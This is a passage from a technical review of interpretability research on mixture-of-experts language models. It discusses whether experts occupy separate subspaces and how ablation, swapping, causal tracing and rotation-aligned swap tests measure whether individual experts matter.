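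Even if the writing columns within each expert of Qwen3-30B-A3B were orthogonal to one another, the experts' full output subspaces would still overlap, because the residual stream has too few dimensions to keep them all separate, as the earlier count showed.

Clean neurons would, however, make it easier to test for separate directions. *The Expert Strikes Back* already counts the experts whose probes score within 95% of the best one for each property and layer. A researcher could take the best neuron for the property from each of these experts and compare the neurons' writing columns. As with the latents in the previous section, if the columns are no closer than those of randomly chosen neurons in the same experts, each expert may have its own direction for the property. This conclusion also requires that the neurons respond to the same tokens when both experts run on them.

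## Does it matter to the output which expert processes a token?

The angle between two experts' subspaces can't show whether one expert could replace the other. Suppose expert A reads the first coordinate of its input and adds that number along some direction, while expert B reads the same coordinate and subtracts it along the same direction. The two experts have the same input and output subspaces but opposite effects on the model. Conversely, as an earlier example showed, two experts can write at right angles to each other and still have the same effect on a later neuron. To learn whether an expert's identity matters, researchers have to change the computation and measure the model's output, as Tian and colleagues did when they added a token's experts one at a time.

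### Removing, swapping and restoring an expert

Researchers can remove an expert to test whether the model's output depends on it, or swap in another expert to test whether that one could make the same contribution. They can also corrupt the prompt and then restore the expert's output from a run on the original prompt, which tests whether that output carries information the corruption destroyed.

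These tests can disagree. Suppose a layer runs experts 1 and 2 with gate weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and a later neuron's readout supports the correct answer. Expert 1's output gives a readout of 4, expert 2's gives 1, and expert 3's would give 3 if the layer had selected it. Corrupting the prompt lowers expert 1's readout to 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Condition | Total readout |
|---|---|
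| Normal run | 3.1 |
| Expert 1 removed | 0.3 |
| Expert 3 in place of expert 1, with the same gate weight | 2.4 |
| Corrupted prompt | 0.65 |
| Corrupted prompt, with expert 1's clean output restored | 3.1 |

Expert 1 looks essential when removed or restored, but expert 3 could do most of its work.

The effect of removing many experts at once also depends on what replaces them. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) pruned half of OLMoE's experts and replaced them with a constant, which raised perplexity from 8.31 to 51.65. Two versions of rerouting gave 42.20 and 98.03. A large rise in perplexity after pruning therefore doesn't by itself show that the missing experts were irreplaceable.

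### Which experts restore a fact?

*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) used restoration to find experts that contribute to factual answers. Its prompts come from CounterFact, a collection of factual prompts that each have a true and a false completion. The method has four steps.

1. Give the model a prompt such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". Record the logit of the true answer, "Virginia", minus that of the false one, "Milan".
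2. Run the prompt again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here the name of the road. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embedding matrix.
3. In this corrupted run, replace one MoE layer's output at the last token with its clean output. The *rescue* is the resulting rise in the logit difference.
4. In the layer with the largest rescue, restore one expert at a time.

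To restore expert e, they add

δₑ = (gₑuₑ in the clean run) − (gₑuₑ in the corrupted run)

to the layer's output. An expert that doesn't run counts as zero, and the gate weights of the others stay as they were. Lu and colleagues chose a layer and an expert using 128 facts and tested them on 128 others.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, they chose expert 69 in layer 44, the layer where restoration works best. Restoring the whole layer raised the logit difference by 0.90 on average, and restoring expert 69 alone raised it by 0.46, or 51.4% as much. But the noise had lowered the difference by about 5.7, so the layer recovered only 16% of the loss and the expert 8%. Restoring the expert never made the true answer the model's top prediction, so a single expert is far from sufficient to recover the answer.

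Expert 69 still did more than the other experts that ran on the same token. To check whether a larger gate weight or a longer output vector alone explained this, Lu and colleagues compared it with the active expert whose gate weight was closest and scaled both patches to the same length. The rescue was then 0.24 for expert 69 and 0.05 for the other expert. A patch taken from a different fact gave −0.03, so expert 69's output depends on the fact.

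If the experts were identical copies, patches of equal length should do about equally well, at least when both experts are active in both the clean and corrupted runs. The difference is good evidence that experts compute different things from the same input. A selection effect can't easily explain it, because the experts are compared on the same token. The difference doesn't show that the experts write in different subspaces.

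Expert 69 ran on 116 of the 128 test prompts. It would have run on 8 if the router had used all experts evenly. Its rescue averaged more than 1 logit for several relations about places, such as a person's place of work, but only 0.02 for genre. Expert 69 may specialise in places, though each relation had only 5 to 12 facts. Lu and colleagues could rank the active experts on 115 facts, and expert 69 was the best on only 53 of those.

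The same method didn't single out an expert in Mixtral. In layer 19, the chosen expert rescued less than the other experts that ran. Lu and colleagues argue that the selected pair matters as a set, because restoring both experts beat restoring random pairs from the layer by 0.30 on average. However, almost all the random pairs included at least one expert that ran in neither the clean nor the corrupted run, so its patch was zero and had no effect. When they compared the selected pair only with pairs of experts that had run at least once, the advantage fell to 0.18.

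### Could other experts do as well?

Causal tracing measures what the selected experts contribute, but not what would have happened with different ones. Yoon and colleagues tested this in four models by changing which experts processed a token. They took the models' own correct solutions to difficult mathematics problems and repeated the following steps for each token.

1. Take the 32 experts with the highest logits in one layer.
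2. Add random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each logit and select the top k. This is equivalent to drawing experts one by one without replacement, with probabilities from the softmax.
3. Recompute the gate weights, run the rest of the model, and record the probability it gives to the next token in the solution.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to get 32 alternative routes.

Each alternative uses as many experts as the standard route, so it takes the same amount of compute. The table shows the results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with tokens grouped by their average probability under the alternatives.

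| | Above 90% | 50% to 90% | Up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Standard route is the best of the 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard route is in the top 10 | 80.5% | 26.5% | 36.7% |
| Probability with the standard route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

On almost four-fifths of tokens, many different sets of experts lead to nearly the same prediction. This could be because earlier layers have already determined the next token, rather than because the experts compute the same thing. In that case, even removing all the experts in the last layer might make little difference, but Yoon and colleagues didn't test this.

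The experts are not interchangeable on the hardest tokens. For these tokens, the best alternative raised the probability by about 20 percentage points in one model and by 12 to 25 points in the other three.

Yoon and colleagues' further conclusion, that the router is uninformative on hard tokens, is less certain. If changing experts raises the probability about as often as it lowers it, the best of 32 attempts will usually beat a single route. The alternatives are also random variations on the standard route, so we'd expect the standard route to rank near the middle and rarely come first. On the hardest tokens, it ranked in the top 10 slightly more often than the 30% expected by chance.

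Retraining only the last layer's router to favor the better routes helped the models solve slightly more competition problems when given several attempts, so the router could learn to choose at least some of those routes.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues made smaller changes in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026). Just before a model answered a multiple-choice question, they replaced one of the eight active experts with a high-scoring inactive one, in one to three layers. The logit difference between the correct answer and the main competing answer moved by an average of 0.08 to 0.12 in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.23 to 0.30 in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, depending on the question set. A shift of 0.12 would change an even split between two answers to 53 to 47, and a shift of 0.30 would change it to 57 to 43.

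Such a swap also affects which experts later layers select. When Xu and colleagues swapped experts in two or three layers of Qwen3.6, at least one other layer selected different experts in 91.5% of cases. Keeping those later selections fixed reduced the average size of the effect only slightly, from 0.108 to 0.098. But the effect of an individual swap changed by 0.058 on average, more than half that size. Swap tests should therefore report results both with later selections fixed and with them free to change.

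Other results suggest that experts are easier to replace. *UniPool* (2026) chose experts at random in one layer at a time across the deeper half of a production model, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by only 1.6 points. But the other layers still routed normally, and multiple-choice benchmarks can miss small changes in the model's output probabilities.

*HDA-MoE* (2026) replaced selected experts with ones that had narrowly missed selection. When the replaced expert was not the top-ranked one, the layer's combined output had an average cosine of 0.949 with the original. This is not strong evidence that the experts are alike, because most of the combined output comes from the experts that were not replaced. Suppose those experts add a vector of length 4, and the replaced expert adds one of length 1 at right angles to it. Substituting another vector of length 1, at right angles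 to both, still gives a cosine of 16/17, or 0.94. The two experts' outputs could therefore have nothing in common. Comparing those outputs directly would avoid this problem.

### Experts with one direction each

The most direct evidence that individual experts have identifiable effects comes from very small experts. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained models with 76 to 84 million parameters on Wikipedia text. Each of the eight layers has 1,024 *rank-one* experts, which compute

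E(x) = b · SiLU(a·x)

Here, a is the only direction the expert reads from, b is the only direction it writes to, and SiLU is a smooth approximation of the ReLU.

To find out what an expert writes, they compared b with the vectors the model uses to score words. One expert, for example, promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier". They read the top ten words for all 8,192 experts and judged about 15% to be clear specialists and another 65% to be moderately polysemantic. The rest mostly handled very common tokens or turned one kind of word into another.

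Interventions changed the output in the ways these labels suggest:

- Removing one expert after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" lowered the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%.
- Preventing the router from selecting a time expert lowered the probability of time words by 34%.
- Replacing the writing direction of a geography expert lowered the probability of place names and similar words by 46%, with no change on unrelated prompts.

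The control for the second result is weak. Blocking random experts had no effect, but only about 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer run on a token, so most of the randomly chosen experts wouldn't have run anyway. Blocking a different expert that did run would be a fairer comparison. Blocking the experts chosen for numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover" also had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected those experts on the test prompts.

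The claim that each expert has its own sub-basis is also much easier to satisfy with these experts. A rank-one expert's output subspace is a line, so any two experts whose writing directions aren't parallel have different subspaces. The stream's 1,024 dimensions are enough for all the experts in a layer to write at right angles to one another, and even random directions would typically be about 88 degrees apart. By contrast, the full output subspaces of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts have to overlap, by the earlier count.

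A rank-one expert is essentially a single neuron that the router can switch on or off, so finding that some of these experts have a clear meaning is similar to finding that some neurons do. It doesn't show whether hundreds of neurons in a larger expert share a set of directions that other experts lack.

A single direction can have several meanings, as Ternovtsii and Bilak's own figure of 65% shows, although they call their experts "monosemantic by construction". Several experts can also share a meaning. An automatic search found a cluster of 36 experts that all promote small whole numbers.

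### The swap-and-align test

Swapping experts in a larger model could test sub-bases directly, with one addition. If expert B does the same work as expert A but in different directions, a plain swap will fail because B reads and writes in the wrong places. Rotating its input and output should then restore the function:

E_A(x) ≈ R_out E_B(R_in x)

R_in turns the directions A reads into those B reads, and R_out turns the directions B writes into those A writes.

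Suppose the stream has four dimensions, expert A writes ReLU(x₁) along the third axis, and expert B writes ReLU(x₂) along the fourth. On the input (3, 0, 0, 0), A writes (0, 0, 3, 0) and B writes nothing. If we rotate the input to (0, 3, 0, 0), B writes (0, 0, 0, 3), which we can rotate to (0, 0, 3, 0), the same output as A's. If B instead wrote ReLU(x₂ − 2), the same rotations would give (0, 0, 1, 0). No rotations would then make the two experts agree on every input, because they compute different functions.

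In a real model, the researcher would keep A's route and gate weight, substitute B's output with and without the rotations, and measure the loss on new text. The share of the damage that alignment repairs is

(L_swap − L_aligned) / (L_swap − L_original)

If the loss is 2.00 originally, 2.10 after a plain swap and 2.02 after an aligned one, alignment repairs 80% of the damage.

| Plain swap | Aligned swap | What it would suggest |
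|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The experts are interchangeable on these tokens |
| Fails | Works, with large rotations | The experts do similar work in different directions |
| Fails | Fails | The experts compute different functions, in the same or different directions |

Only the middle row would be strong evidence for separate sub-bases. The last row would not settle the question, because experts with their own sub-bases might also do entirely different work.

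If the researcher has pairs of vectors to match, the best-fitting rotation has an exact solution, known as *orthogonal Procrustes*. With B's outputs as the rows of X and A's outputs on the same tokens as the rows of Y, the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ gives the rotation UVᵀ (which may include a reflection). The inputs have no such pairs, because there is no known correspondence between A's tokens and B's. The researcher would have to search for R_in and refit R_out for each candidate.

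This resembles *model stitching*, which joins the first part of one network to the last part of another through a fitted map. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) uses stitching to compare image classifiers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) distinguishes maps fitted to match the target network's activations from maps fitted to improve task performance. Fitting the map to A's outputs is safer here, because a map trained to improve next-token prediction could learn to perform some of the computation itself.

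Even so, the maps could be too flexible. Two unrestricted rotations in Qwen3-30B-A3B's stream together have about 4.2 million free parameters, nearly as many as the 4.7 million weights in one expert. The researcher could limit the maps to each expert's main directions, and should run the same procedure with an untrained expert in place of B. A rotated copy of A would be a useful positive control, because a plain swap should fail and an aligned one should work perfectly.

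Good alignment between two experts' hidden states would not be enough to show that the experts compute the same thing. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared language models trained separately on different languages, and one rotation raised the rate at which a sentence's vector retrieved its translation from 0.2% to 88.7%. A rotation may likewise align the hidden states of two experts that compute different things.

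A search of preprints finds no study that has run the swap-and-align test on a language model's experts. Several have done parts of it:

- *Improving Parameter Utilization by Sharing Neural Experts Across Layers in Transformers* (2026) replaced experts in late layers with similar ones from early layers, but without rotating anything.
- *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) used Procrustes rotations to compare routers across layers, not experts.
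- *Shape Mutating Expert Compression* (2026) reordered experts' neurons to match one another before compressing them.
- *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) matched the experts of two separate models, also by reordering.

Reordering neurons can't replace the rotations, because it leaves every direction an expert reads or writes unchanged.

A measurement that takes less compute could identify promising pairs. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) measures whether two sets of vectors have the same pattern of similarities between tokens, and rotating either set doesn't affect it. If A writes (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) on three tokens and B writes (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3), their CKA is 1 even though their directions are 90 degrees apart. *Function Over Form* (2026) already computes CKA between experts' outputs on the same inputs. Pairs with a high CKA and large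 principal angles would be the best candidates for the full test, provided their CKA is well above that of untrained experts. The outputs of untrained experts can also look alike because they receive the same inputs.
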